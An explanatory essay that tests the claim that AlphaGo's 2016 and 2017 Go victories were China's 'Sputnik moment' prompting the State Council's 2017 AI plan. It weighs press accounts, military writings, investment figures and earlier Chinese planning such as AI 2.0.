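# AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment": the claim, the evidence and the critics

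## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a computer program made by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Less than two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, released a plan to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030. Journalists, policy analysts and the investor Kai-Fu Lee linked these events by calling AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", the shock that alerted the country to AI, prompted the plan and started a race with the United States. The phrase refers to October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit and Americans, alarmed that they had fallen behind, set about catching up.

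### Go, AlphaGo and the two matches

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The game is probably more than 2,500 years old, and scholars in ancient China had to master it as one of four arts, as Kai-Fu Lee recounts in *AI Superpowers* (2018), which contains the fullest version of the Sputnik story. The basic rules fit in nine sentences, but there are more possible positions than atoms in the known universe. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied largely on special hardware that generated and scored positions at great speed. Go has too many possible continuations for that method to work, and nobody knew how to write a rule for judging who is ahead in a half-finished game. In the early 2000s, professionals could still beat the best programs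 after giving them a head start of ten stones or more.

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, used deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from many examples, to get around the problem. AlphaGo's neural networks learned to pick out promising moves and to estimate which side was winning, so the program had to search only a tiny share of the possible continuations.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean, four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, losing the fourth game. It beat Ke Jie in all three of their games in Wuzhen, in eastern China, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. Ke Jie lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the other two.

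### The 2017 plan

The State Council completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The plan has three target dates, each with a general goal and a figure for the size of the industry (English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*).

| Target date | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
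| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | China is the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The core target for 2030 came to almost $150 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The plan acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it described AI as "a new focus of international competition" in which other developed countries were already drawing up strategies. It also discussed ageing, health care, pollution and economic growth at length, and these have little to do with any rival.

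### What the first Sputnik set off

Sputnik 1 was a 183-pound metal sphere containing a radio beacon. The historian Roger Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, compares its effect on American opinion to that of Pearl Harbor. Within a month, the Soviet Union launched a second, much heavier satellite with a dog aboard. The United States invited the press to watch its own launch on 6 December 1957, but the rocket rose about three feet and disintegrated. By then Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, had opened hearings on what had gone wrong. President Eisenhower resisted proposals for a new space agency until February 1958, when he gave way and asked his science adviser for a plan. He signed the law creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) on 29 July, and the agency started work on 1 October, less than a year after Sputnik 1's launch.

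Schools and universities gained too, through the National Defense Education Act, which became law on 2 September 1958. According to Federal Education Policy's *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, the act authorised fellowships and student loans and gave the states money to improve the teaching of science, mathematics and modern languages.

Much of this began earlier than the popular account suggests. The United States had announced a satellite programme, Project Vanguard, in 1955. According to the chapter on Sputnik in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, an army rocket climbed high enough in September 1956 to put a satellite in orbit, but the army had warned its engineers not to load one. NASA grew out of an aviation research body founded in 1915, which had been moving into space research during the 1950s. Ponte (2016), in *The First Line of Defense*, treats the education act as the end point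 of a process that educators and officials had begun nearly two decades earlier. Urban, in *More than science and Sputnik*, emphasises the role of two Alabama politicians, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, who wanted federal money for education in any form they could get it.

Whether Americans panicked over Sputnik is itself disputed. *Eisenhower for Our Time* summarises the work of the historian Yanek Mieczkowski, who argues that most did not, and that politicians and journalists generated the crisis, some of them because they saw that Eisenhower was vulnerable.

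Stewart McClure, chief clerk of Hill's Senate committee, gave a first-hand account of what Sputnik changed in the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983). The Senate had passed one education bill after another, and all had died in the House of Representatives. After the launch, McClure wrote Hill a memorandum urging him to use the opportunity, and within months the committee had a bill with "defense" in its title. McClure thought the title horrible, but asked, "How could you attack it?" Davis (2011), in *The NDEA and American Education*, agrees with Urban that the act was not mainly about science, but maintains that the reaction to Sputnik made it possible. Davis recalls a rival bill of 1958, for teachers' salaries and school buildings, that never reached the floor of either house. The comparison is imperfect, because Congress had never passed general aid of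 that kind and might have balked anyway. Eisenhower's conduct is better evidence, because he accepted more defence spending than he thought necessary and a larger federal role in education than he was comfortable with, presumably under pressure.

The original case therefore shows fairly exactly what a Sputnik moment requires. A shock must lead people, or at least those with influence, to believe that their country is behind in something important. The belief can be mistaken. Launius, for example, calls the American gap of 1957 an illusion. The country must also respond in a way it otherwise would not have, or not as soon or on the same scale. This last condition is the hardest to establish, because a plan can follow a shock without being caused by it. But evidence that officials were already at work before the shock does not refute the claim, since American officials were already at work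 in 1957.

### How AlphaGo got the name

The comparison appeared in the press on the day the Chinese government released its plan. The New York Times cited two unnamed professors who had advised the government in describing AlphaGo's success as "a sort of Sputnik moment for China" that opened the way to new funding. AI Business reprinted the article as *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017). Because the article paraphrases the professors, it is unclear whether they or the newspaper came up with the comparison. It is also unclear which match the comparison refers to, because the article had just mentioned both.

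Other outlets quickly repeated the phrase. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017) credited it to the New York Times. On 3 August, The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017) also presented AlphaGo as a second Sputnik. All three articles, including the one in the Times, relied on the same two professors, but a reader that summer could have taken the idea for common knowledge. The Axios and Verge headlines also referred to a war and a battle, which the professors had not mentioned.

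In late 2017, Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, turned the phrase into an argument. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, he wrote that Sputnik frightened the United States into action because it revealed both that rocketry was a critical technology and that America was behind in it. In Allen's view, the match with Lee Sedol taught China the same two lessons about AI, and a national strategy followed "only a year later". His version is more precise than the phrase alone because it explains why a board game might move a government. But Allen was writing to persuade Americans. He wanted Washington to stop cutting its research budgets, and a China that had already woken up to AI made a useful contrast. He also described the Chinese plan as a promise to lead the world by 2025, although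 the State Council had set that goal for 2030.

Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* brought the phrase to a much wider public in 2018. He made it the title of his first chapter, which is *Chinas Sputnik-Moment* in the 2019 German edition. The chapter opens with nineteen-year-old Ke Jie rubbing his temples over the board as he slowly loses to AlphaGo. Lee writes that some Americans saw AlphaGo's victories as the triumph of Western technology companies over the rest of the world. From his office in Zhongguancun, the Beijing district where many technology firms are based, he saw people who took the victories as "both a challenge and an inspiration".

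He then compares China's reaction with America's reaction to Sputnik. In the United States, the satellite caused public anxiety, which led to NASA, funding for mathematics and science teaching, and eventually the moon landing. In China, he says, the match with Lee Sedol drew more than 280 million viewers and set off an "artificial intelligence fever" overnight. Investors, founders and students turned to AI, and the central government issued its plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last game. Elsewhere in the book he likens that plan to President Kennedy's speech calling for a moon landing. People who repeat the story tend to leave out his concession that the buzz in China "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik"; he claims that it spurred on the Chinese technology community, which is much less than a national panic.

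Kai-Fu Lee writes that Chinese venture capitalists responded to the government's call by investing record sums in AI, so that in 2017 they supplied 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for the field. This step in the account is weaker than it looks, because the plan appeared in late July of that year and some of the money must have gone out before the call was published.

Rogier Creemers, one of the plan's translators, criticized the comparison with Kennedy before the book came out. In an August 2017 essay, part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, he wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot". Sending someone to the moon and back was a simple and clear objective, whereas the plan struck him as a wish list, with several passages included to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. He traced it to China's long habit of central planning, but still expected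 the government to put considerable resources behind it.

Kai-Fu Lee was well placed to observe all this, but he also had a stake in it. He studied AI at Carnegie Mellon University, and in 1986 he wrote a program that beat a member of the world championship team at Othello, a simpler relative of Go. He later held senior posts at Apple and Microsoft and ran Google's business in China. Since 2009 he has headed Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm he founded, according to the website for *AI Superpowers*. The Asia Society's *Dr. Kai Fu Lee* describes the firm as an investment platform for AI companies. Such an investor benefits when other people believe that Chinese AI is taking off with state support. That doesn't discredit what he observed, but he worked among founders and financiers, and he is a better witness to their mood than to the State Council's reasoning.

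### Which match was the shock?

People who use the phrase do not agree on the event it refers to. The Economist's review of the book, reprinted in the Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2018), dates the Sputnik moment to 27 May 2017, the day of Ke Jie's final defeat. Newsweek (2019) also tells the story through Ke Jie. Allen chose Lee Sedol, and so did the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and his co-author in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*. Their essay also makes the strongest claim about what followed, which it credits to Kai-Fu Lee's book. It says that President Xi Jinping reacted personally to the champion's defeat, declared that China had to lead in AI and set the targets. However, the essay later misdates the match with Lee Sedol to 2017. Kai-Fu Lee himself builds his opening scene around Ke Jie but dates the fever to the earlier match.

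The disagreement matters because the two matches could not have had the same influence on the plan. Ke Jie's defeat is the more dramatic story, since a Chinese champion lost in China to an American company's machine. Newsweek says most of China was watching, but the New York Times reported that live video coverage was blocked there at the last minute. The huge audience that Kai-Fu Lee cites was for the match in Seoul. Ke Jie's last game also came only six weeks before the plan was completed, which is very little time to conceive a long document covering most of the economy and get it through a bureaucracy that works by consensus. The 2017 match might have added urgency or helped with publicity. If AlphaGo had a deeper influence on the plan, it almost certainly came from the Seoul match in March 2016, sixteen months before the plan was completed.

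### Three claims in one phrase

"China's Sputnik moment" bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The modest version of the claim, or the attention claim, is that AlphaGo made Chinese officials, investors and members of the public take AI more seriously. Testimony from people who changed their minds would support it, as would a jump in press coverage or investment after March 2016. But interest in AI was rising all over the world in those years. Creemers and his colleagues remarked in 2017 that the global enthusiasm had resonated in China "as much as anywhere on earth". A rise in China therefore supports the claim only if it was sharper than the rise elsewhere or closely followed the matches.

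The policy claim is that AlphaGo caused, hastened or enlarged the 2017 plan. Showing that it caused the plan would require evidence that nothing comparable was in preparation before the match with Lee Sedol. A weaker finding, that officials moved a deadline or raised a budget because of the match, would be enough to show that it hastened or enlarged the plan. The evidence to look for is dated planning documents and the recollections of people who helped draft the plan, along with some way to rule out other pressures on the government at the time.

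The race claim goes furthest. It is the claim that AlphaGo led to the plan, which then set off a contest between the United States and China for leadership in AI. It has every weakness of the policy claim, and it also requires evidence that American officials changed course in response to the plan and that the two governments were not already competing over AI for other reasons. The parallel with 1957 is also weakest here, because a hostile government launched Sputnik, whereas a private company built AlphaGo and took it to Wuzhen for an event that it organised with Chinese authorities.

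## What evidence is there that AlphaGo changed minds in China?

### Two unnamed professors

Paul Mozur (2017) introduced the Sputnik comparison in a New York Times article. He relied on two unnamed professors, whose accounts are still the closest available evidence to inside testimony.

Other writers reworded his account of what the professors had told him. Quartz reported the professors as saying that the Go defeats "played a role" in the State Council's ambitions. The Verge wrote that the games had "galvanized the country's politicians", and CNAS (2017), Allen's think tank, reproduced this wording on its site. Clark (2017), in the newsletter *Import AI Issue 52*, did not mention the professors and stated flatly that AlphaGo had "helped provoke" the plan, referring readers to the Times for more.

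The professors were probably in a position to know something. According to The Verge, they had helped to shape the plan, and they spoke in the month it came out, before the Sputnik story was familiar enough to influence their memories. But nobody can check which officials they had dealt with, and academics who work on AI benefit when politicians believe the field needs money. Their testimony links AlphaGo to the plan, but doesn't establish whether the plan would have come later, or been smaller, without the matches.

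One report from before the plan also suggests that AlphaGo changed minds. During the Ke Jie match, a Reuters reporter wrote that AI had "shot up the agenda" of China's top policymakers since Lee Sedol's defeat. Fortune carried the article as *Google's AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017). The reporter cited Premier Li Keqiang's mention of AI, for the first time, in his annual work report, which lists the government's priorities. This evidence is independent of Mozur's professors, but it shows only that policymakers' attention to AI rose after Lee's defeat, not that the defeat caused it.

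### An army studies a board game

Chinese military officers' reactions are much better documented because the officers published them. Elsa Kania, an American analyst who reads their journals in Chinese, drew attention to these reactions about six weeks before the plan came out. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, usually learns from other countries' wars, but Kania (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that its thinking about AI had been influenced "not by a war but by a game".

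Eighteen days after AlphaGo's match in Seoul ended, the journal China Military Science published a summary of a workshop on the match and its meaning for military command. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) notes that the participants came from the National Defense University, the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Science, which directly advises the commission in charge of the armed forces. They concluded that AI could devise better stratagems than a human player, according to a later report in The Economist quoted by the American Go E-Journal's *Go Spotting* (2019). Some of AlphaGo's moves had baffled experts and then turned out to be strong, and a commander would naturally want a machine that could baffle an enemy in the same way.

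Officers were still writing about the match more than a year later. In June 2017 two contributors to the PLA's newspaper asked whether AI could replace commanders, and argued that in Go "the board may be likened to the battlefield". The PLA has little recent experience of combat and relies heavily on simulations and war games to work out how it should fight, so it has more reason than most people to treat a machine outplanning the best human strategist at a board game as evidence about war.

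Kania herself hedged, writing that the match "seemingly" captured the PLA's imagination and that the armed forces had no agreed theory of AI in war. Her notes also show that the interest predated the match. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the National Defense University, had been writing about warfare with intelligent machines since the early 2000s, and published an article on the subject in the PLA's newspaper in January 2016, six weeks before AlphaGo played in Seoul. PLA writers were also following the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, which relied on AI and robotics to keep America's military lead, and Deep Green, a mid-2000s American project to help commanders compare courses of action.

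This makes it hard to say what AlphaGo added. In an August 2016 article, the PLA's Joint Staff Department called for AI in operational command, and the 2017 plan lists support for command decisions among its military uses. Both fit what the workshop had discussed, but they fit Deep Green just as well, and the Joint Staff Department presented its article as a study of remarks Xi Jinping had made on a visit to a command centre. AlphaGo probably gave officers who already cared about AI a vivid example and gave their colleagues a reason to listen.

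### Scientists, delegates and the premier

AlphaGo played its first game against Lee Sedol on 9 March 2016, during the "two sessions", the annual meetings in Beijing of China's legislature and its main advisory body. Many prominent scientists and executives are members. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected members' reactions that day for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *围棋人机大战* ("the man–machine battle at Go").

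Wang Yongtian, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology and a keen Go player, had expected Lee Sedol to win. He found the result "a bit frightening" and recalled Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI. His is the only clear case in the article of someone changing their mind. Yi Jianqiang, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, thought the match might act as a "detonator" that would speed up AI and draw more people into research. The quantum physicist Pan Jianwei saw nothing to make a fuss about, since computers were bound to win any game with clear rules eventually.

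Lin Huimin, who directed a national computer science laboratory, warned against exaggerating the result. Lin argued that Go has fixed rules and a finite number of possible games, whereas many human activities can't be measured in that way. The objection seems even stronger against the officers' analogy, because generals don't see the whole battlefield the way Go players see the whole board.

Hours after AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol, Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering laughed and said that the game showed AI had become stronger. He added that the academy was already rolling out a plan called AI 2.0 to seize the technological high ground. AlphaGo's win was too recent to have prompted that work.

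The reaction of Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of the speech recognition company iFlytek and a delegate to the legislature, may be the most revealing. Liu had bet on AlphaGo and was not surprised when it won. But according to Beijing Review's *China Expects Greater AI Support* (2016), the victory was "heartening news" for people lobbying the two sessions for more government support for AI, and Liu was telling delegates that China "must seize this time". Stewart McClure had used Sputnik in much the same way to revive a stalled education bill. AlphaGo mattered even without changing the minds of people like Liu, because it gave them an audience.

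On 24 March 2016, Liu joined a televised debate on AI at the Boao Forum, an annual conference of Asian business and political leaders. According to Boao Forum for Asia's *机器人与人工智能* (2016), the guests began by discussing AlphaGo. A week later, Fortune (2016) reported that a Chinese team intended to challenge AlphaGo with its own program by the end of the year. The team announced the plan at a forum on the match and Chinese AI that the national Go and AI associations organised jointly. Kania found no sign that the challenge took place.

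China's premier, Li Keqiang, was calmer. At his press conference on 16 March, the day after the last game in Seoul, a Japanese reporter asked him about relations between China, Japan and South Korea, and he brought up AlphaGo without prompting. According to the transcript in China Daily's *2016李克强总理记者会文字实录(双语)* (2016), he called it a "lighthearted topic" that showed how much culture the three countries shared. He declined to comment on who had won, remarked that humans had made the machine anyway, and suggested cooperation in smart manufacturing. A premier would be unlikely to admit alarm in front of the foreign press, so his remarks don't rule out private worry. But they show that the top of the government was aware of the match within a week, and that Li saw no need to treat it as a national setback.

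### Viewers, censors and students

Kai-Fu Lee puts the Chinese audience for the Seoul match at more than 280 million. Totals of this kind can count the same person once for every game, but even a much smaller audience would be enormous. It is less clear how much of the audience was interested in AI, since many viewers presumably watched for the Go. Allen, in his post for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought it unsurprising that the match drew more attention in China than in the United States, given the place of Go in Chinese culture.

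Some of the anxiety was about Go itself. Qian Jianlun, who taught the game to preschool children in Wuzhen, felt a crisis coming after Lee Sedol's defeat and feared that AI would kill the game, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future*. This fear did not concern China's position relative to the United States, and by the time Ke Jie lost, Qian was thinking about how to use AI in teaching.

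There is better evidence that the public began to notice AI itself. *2016年信息科学热点回眸* (Wan, 2017), a review of the year in information science for a Chinese journal, named AlphaGo's win as the event that triggered public interest in AI. Wan contrasted this with Microsoft's announcement in October 2016 of a system that transcribed English conversation with fewer errors than professional transcribers. Researchers had pursued that goal since the 1970s, but the media paid little attention. If AI's general progress had been enough to excite people, the Microsoft result should have excited them too.

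For the second match, a censorship order quoted in Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* barred Chinese websites from broadcasting Ke Jie's games live "in any form and without exception". Axios took the ban as an attempt to hide "its champion's humiliation". That explanation is doubtful, because Chinese news outlets covered the match widely and Ke Jie posted about it to some 3.5 million followers on the social network Weibo. Kania suggested that the censors' concern might have been Google, which had left the Chinese market in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and hacking and was using the event to court Beijing. The ban is therefore weak evidence about whether officials felt that China had fallen behind.

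Kai-Fu Lee is the main source for AlphaGo's effect on universities and start-ups. In the passage reproduced by the Asia Society, he describes students enrolling in advanced degrees and streaming foreign researchers' lectures on their phones, and founders "simply rebranding their companies to catch the AI wave". He gives no enrolment figures there. The rebranding is believable, but it may show only that founders changed their minds about what investors like.

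### The money, and the problem of timing

Investors' tastes had shifted by January 2017. Over the new year, an online player called Master won 60 fast games against the best professionals of China, Japan and South Korea before its operators admitted that it was a new version of AlphaGo. The journalists Fu, Wang and colleagues (2017) reported that these wins had "reheated" AI in China. Several investors told them that young companies seeking money now needed an AI strategy, where earlier they had needed a mobile one. This was six months before the plan, so the government's call for investment cannot have caused the shift. It is less certain that AlphaGo did, because the journalists were the ones who connected the two.

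The usual evidence of a boom is Kai-Fu Lee's claim that Chinese investors supplied 48 per cent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017. Newsweek repeated the figure and added that private investors had put $4.5 billion into AI in the five years to 2017. It isn't quite clear whose money the percentage covers, because Lee writes of what Chinese investors supplied, while the Belfer Center essay compares what Chinese and American start-ups received, which can include money from abroad. A few very large deals can also change a single year's share substantially.

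Even a perfect figure would not prove that AlphaGo caused the rise in funding, because a rise that follows an event may have other causes. Deep learning was improving quickly in 2016, which is why AlphaGo could win. The same progress made speech recognition and computer vision more useful, so it would have attracted investors to AI even if DeepMind had never built a Go program. The enthusiasm was also worldwide, as Creemers and colleagues pointed out, and by Kania's account Chinese researchers were publishing more deep learning papers than Americans as early as 2014. Isolating AlphaGo's effect would take more than an annual total for 2017. Someone would have to show that Chinese funding departed from its earlier path soon after March 2016, and by more than funding elsewhere did.

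Writers on the plan have made the same inference from dates. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* notes that the plan came two months after Ke Jie's defeat, concedes that this may be a coincidence, and argues that the prospect of losing to the Americans would "scare the wits out of Beijing". That may well be right, but it is a guess about how officials felt.

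### Did Xi Jinping react personally?

A documented reaction from President Xi Jinping would be stronger evidence than all the viewing figures. Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, seemed to supply one when they referred to Xi's personal reaction to the Go defeat in their Belfer Center essay.

Their notes cite no source for Xi's personal reaction. They introduce the statement as part of Kai-Fu Lee's summary of events, but they cite his book only for the phrase "Sputnik moment" and the role of data in AI. Lee's own passage on the plan credits it to "the Chinese central government" and does not mention Xi. Their note on Xi's targets cites testimony that the researcher Jeffrey Ding gave to a congressional commission, but only for the targets themselves. Schmidt was Google's chairman when AlphaGo played in Seoul and could have heard something in private, but the essay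 doesn't claim that he did. Allen's later report, CNAS (2019), does list Xi among the leaders who consider AI critical to future military and economic power, but that doesn't show that AlphaGo shocked him.

Without the evidence involving Xi, the policy claim depends on two anonymous professors and the order of events. These support little more than the claim in an essay published by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, that worry over Western AI, as demonstrated by AlphaGo, "catalyzed to some extent" the Chinese government's decision to back the technology. The evidence for the attention claim is much stronger, at least for the military and the general public, although many of the scientists and executives who made most use of AlphaGo were already convinced. None of these witnesses discussed Washington's response, so their accounts don't support the race claim.

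## Was China already planning before AlphaGo, and what else pushed it?

Chinese officials were working on AI before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and sceptics of the policy claim start from that fact. The most important sceptic here is Jeffrey Ding, who published a report on China's AI strategy in March 2018 while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He organised it around four "myths", but his position on AlphaGo is milder than that word suggests.

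### What Ding disputes

The first myth Ding (2018) disputes in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* is that the 2017 plan "was the starting point of China's AI planning". He argues that the plan formalized an existing focus on AI among companies and local governments, and that its drafters took important parts of it from older science and technology plans. Yet his introduction calls Lee Sedol's defeat "one turning point" in China's view of AI. He also repeats the testimony of Mozur's two professors in strong terms, writing that AlphaGo made officials immediately reconsider the country's AI strategy.

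Ding's later comments are consistent with this. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), he said the plan reflected momentum in companies and in cities such as Shenzhen. He said the central government was "riding the wave", a phrase he credited to Paul Triolo (one of the plan's translators) and others. He went a little further in *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (2020), an interview with Wiblin and Harris, where he said that Beijing was following the lead of firms and local governments.

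Ding's fullest comment on the AlphaGo story comes from another podcast, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. The host asked him to imagine that America's Joint Chiefs of Staff all belonged to a chess club, saw a computer beat a champion and decided they had to act. Ding thought the comparison fair, but only for "one substream of Chinese reactions". Others had followed the field for years and were already investing in it. Megvii and YITU, two of China's top facial recognition companies, date from 2011 and 2012. He accepted the attention claim, adding that AlphaGo "definitely raised the public consciousness" of AI. *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* shows that by 2023 he was using "Sputnik moment" to describe the Western reaction to the 2017 plan instead.

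### Counting the days

Most of the dates below come from Ding's 2018 report. His one error that matters here is dating the Ke Jie match to May 2016, a year too early. Several entries concern megaprojects, which are research programmes that the Chinese state selects for large, long-term funding.

| Date | Step | Before the Lee Sedol match (March 2016)? | Before the Ke Jie match (May 2017)? |
|---|---|---|---|
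| February 2006 | Fifteen-year science plan with 16 megaprojects | Yes | Yes |
| 2015 | "Internet Plus" policy | Yes | Yes |
| By 9 March 2016 | AI 2.0 study at the Chinese Academy of Engineering | Yes | Yes |
| April 2016 | Robotics industry plan | No, by weeks | Yes |
| May 2016 | Three-year AI plan | No, by about two months | Yes |
| July 2016 | New list of 15 megaprojects, without AI | No | Yes |
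| 1 September 2016 | Expert committee for AI 2.0 | No | Yes |
| February 2017 | AI 2.0 becomes the 16th megaproject | No | Yes |
| March 2017 | Premier's work report mentions AI for the first time | No | Yes |
| 8 July 2017 | State Council completes the 2017 plan | No | No |

The State Council dated its notice of the plan 42 days after Ke Jie's last game and published it 54 days after. That is little time to prepare such a document, judging by the science plan of 2006. Some 2,000 bureaucrats, researchers and business managers helped draft that plan, by Ding's account, and they quarrelled so badly that the dispute became public. Prominent scientists were criticising a draft in the journal *Nature* in autumn 2004, more than a year before the State Council issued the final version.

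Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo, by contrast, came 480 days before the State Council completed the 2017 plan. The 2006 plan took about that long to go from the disputed draft to publication, so a shock in March 2016 could have affected both the timing and the contents of the 2017 plan.

The AlphaGo match could hardly have produced the two plans that came out that spring. Three central agencies published the robotics plan within weeks of the match, so they must have done most of the drafting beforehand. The Chinese text of the three-year AI plan describes it as a way of carrying out "Internet Plus", the State Council's policy of spreading internet technology through the economy, which dates from 2015, the year before the match. The plan called for shared libraries of training data, computing clusters for very large deep learning systems and an AI market on the order of 100 billion yuan.

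They also wanted China's AI technology and industry to be broadly level with the rest of the world by 2018. The 2017 plan sets much the same goal for 2020. So a policy that grew out of Internet Plus already aimed to catch up, and the later plan allowed two more years for it. The bigger change in 2017 was the promise to lead by 2030, which came through AI 2.0.

### AI 2.0

AI 2.0 was the Chinese Academy of Engineering's proposal for a national AI programme. Pan Yunhe, who led the work, made the public case for it in the journal *Engineering*. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) gives no starting date for the academy's study, so we can't tell from the paper alone whether the study began before the Lee Sedol match. Pan's remark on 9 March 2016 that the academy was already rolling out AI 2.0 is better evidence. He might have meant anything from a few meetings to a finished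 draft, but the remark puts the start of the work before AlphaGo's first win.

AlphaGo plays a small part in Pan's paper. He counts it among the breakthroughs that raised expectations of AI, and mentions that it shocked much of the media. Later he uses it as an example of turning data into knowledge, alongside DeepMind software that saved electricity in Google's data centres. He mainly argues that AI projects fail when they don't suit the information available at the time. Japan, for instance, spent $850 million on an intelligent computer between 1982 and 1992 without solving the key technical problems. Pan argues that phones, sensors and the internet have since changed what is possible, and that China needs AI for its cities, factories and hospitals. More than 330 Chinese cities were already trying to become "intelligent".

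None of this reads like a response to a national humiliation. But Pan was writing in English for a journal with foreign readers, and he ended by recommending international cooperation. If the academy was alarmed about the United States, he probably would not have said so there.

Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a short notice about one of its professors, reports that the academy founded an expert committee for AI 2.0 on 1 September. The science ministry had commissioned the academy to draw up a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. The notice also mentions an idea approved by "the governor of China", presumably a clumsy translation of a term for a national leader.

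The 2017 plan's best-known goal, for 2030, was therefore at least ten months old when the State Council completed the plan. It was on paper almost nine months before Ke Jie played AlphaGo, but less than six months after Lee Sedol's defeat. This timing makes it harder to dismiss AlphaGo's influence entirely, because Pan's remark of 9 March does not show that the goal already existed then.

The two projects also overlap in content. Pan recommended research on five topics that reappear in the first section of the 2017 plan: big data, "crowd intelligence" (many people solving problems together online), the combination of text, sound and images, human–machine hybrids, and autonomous systems. Pan later headed the 27-member committee that advised the government on carrying out the plan, according to *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*,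 published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The 2017 plan evidently grew in large part out of a study that began before the match in Seoul, which rules out the strongest version of the policy claim, that AlphaGo started the planning.

### The White House reports

Ding's leading candidate for a trigger other than AlphaGo is a set of three reports that the Obama administration published in late 2016, on the future of AI, a strategy for federal research, and automation's effects on the economy. Ding told Wiblin that Chinese strategists had thought China was behind, because of these reports and because Japan, which they saw as a robot superpower, had issued a series of robotics plans. Americans who read the 2017 plan tended to assume that China had moved first.

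The best-known evidence for this is a pair of jumps in searches on Baidu, China's main search engine. DeNisco Rayome (2019), in *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, quoted Ding as saying that searches for "artificial intelligence" spiked after the Lee Sedol match, which he called "a watershed moment", and that "a similar spike" followed the White House reports. The article first appeared on the technology site TechRepublic, and Boston Global Forum (2019) reposted it ten days later. In his 2018 report, Ding cited the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese research body, as finding that the AlphaGo spike was the year's largest.

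Search data are good evidence for the attention claim because they record a reaction close to the event. They are much weaker evidence about policy, since most people searching on Baidu were not drafting government plans. The first White House report coincided with a spike in searches, but something else that October may have caused it, as it seems a little unlikely that an American policy paper prompted so many searches.

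Other evidence suggests that specialists noticed the reports. Kania told DeNisco Rayome that they drew more attention in China than in the United States, and that people in China took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national strategy, which it had not quite done by 2019. Ding mentions that some analysts found similarities between the reports and the 2017 plan. He also quotes a book by researchers at the technology company Tencent and a government think tank, who wrote that China had followed the United States and Canada in releasing a national AI strategy. Ding cautions about his own reading that analysts easily assume another country interprets events as they would.

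The first of the White House reports came out in October 2016, after China's science ministry had already commissioned a strategy for leading in AI by 2030, so the reports did not give China that goal. They may have helped get AI onto the megaproject list the following February, or shaped the wording of the final plan. If they did matter, it was because they convinced Chinese officials that America was ahead. That would also be a Sputnik moment, set off by government reports, though Kania's account suggests that officials would have been reacting partly to a strategy that the US never launched.

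### Cities, companies and growth

Local governments account for more than half of China's public spending on science and technology, according to Ding. Officials in Hefei built up a cluster of speech recognition firms around the company iFlytek and a leading university. Hangzhou did something similar with Alibaba, the e-commerce company based there, offering start-ups tax credits and subsidised computing. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council released its plan.

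Sceptics can easily read too much into examples like these. Tianjin's fund came before the 2017 plan, which refutes Ding's "myth", but it also came about fifteen months after the match in Seoul, which may have influenced city officials too. Companies such as Megvii are better evidence because they were in business years earlier, but a start-up's founders can believe in AI long before a ministry does.

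Ding considers economic benefit the "primary, immediate driving force" behind China's development of AI. The country could no longer count on a growing workforce, so it needed each worker to produce more. In the McKinsey podcast, he described a Chinese company that wanted to use computer vision to inspect knives on the production line. Leading Chinese manufacturers had a defect rate of about 1 per cent, he said, against 0.2 or 0.3 per cent for similar products in Germany, South Korea or Switzerland. In his part of the essay he wrote with colleagues, Creemers also starts from productivity. He explains that China's leaders define one "dominant contradiction" for each historical period and see their other problems as stemming from it. At the time, it was the gap between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity, which science and technology were supposed to close.

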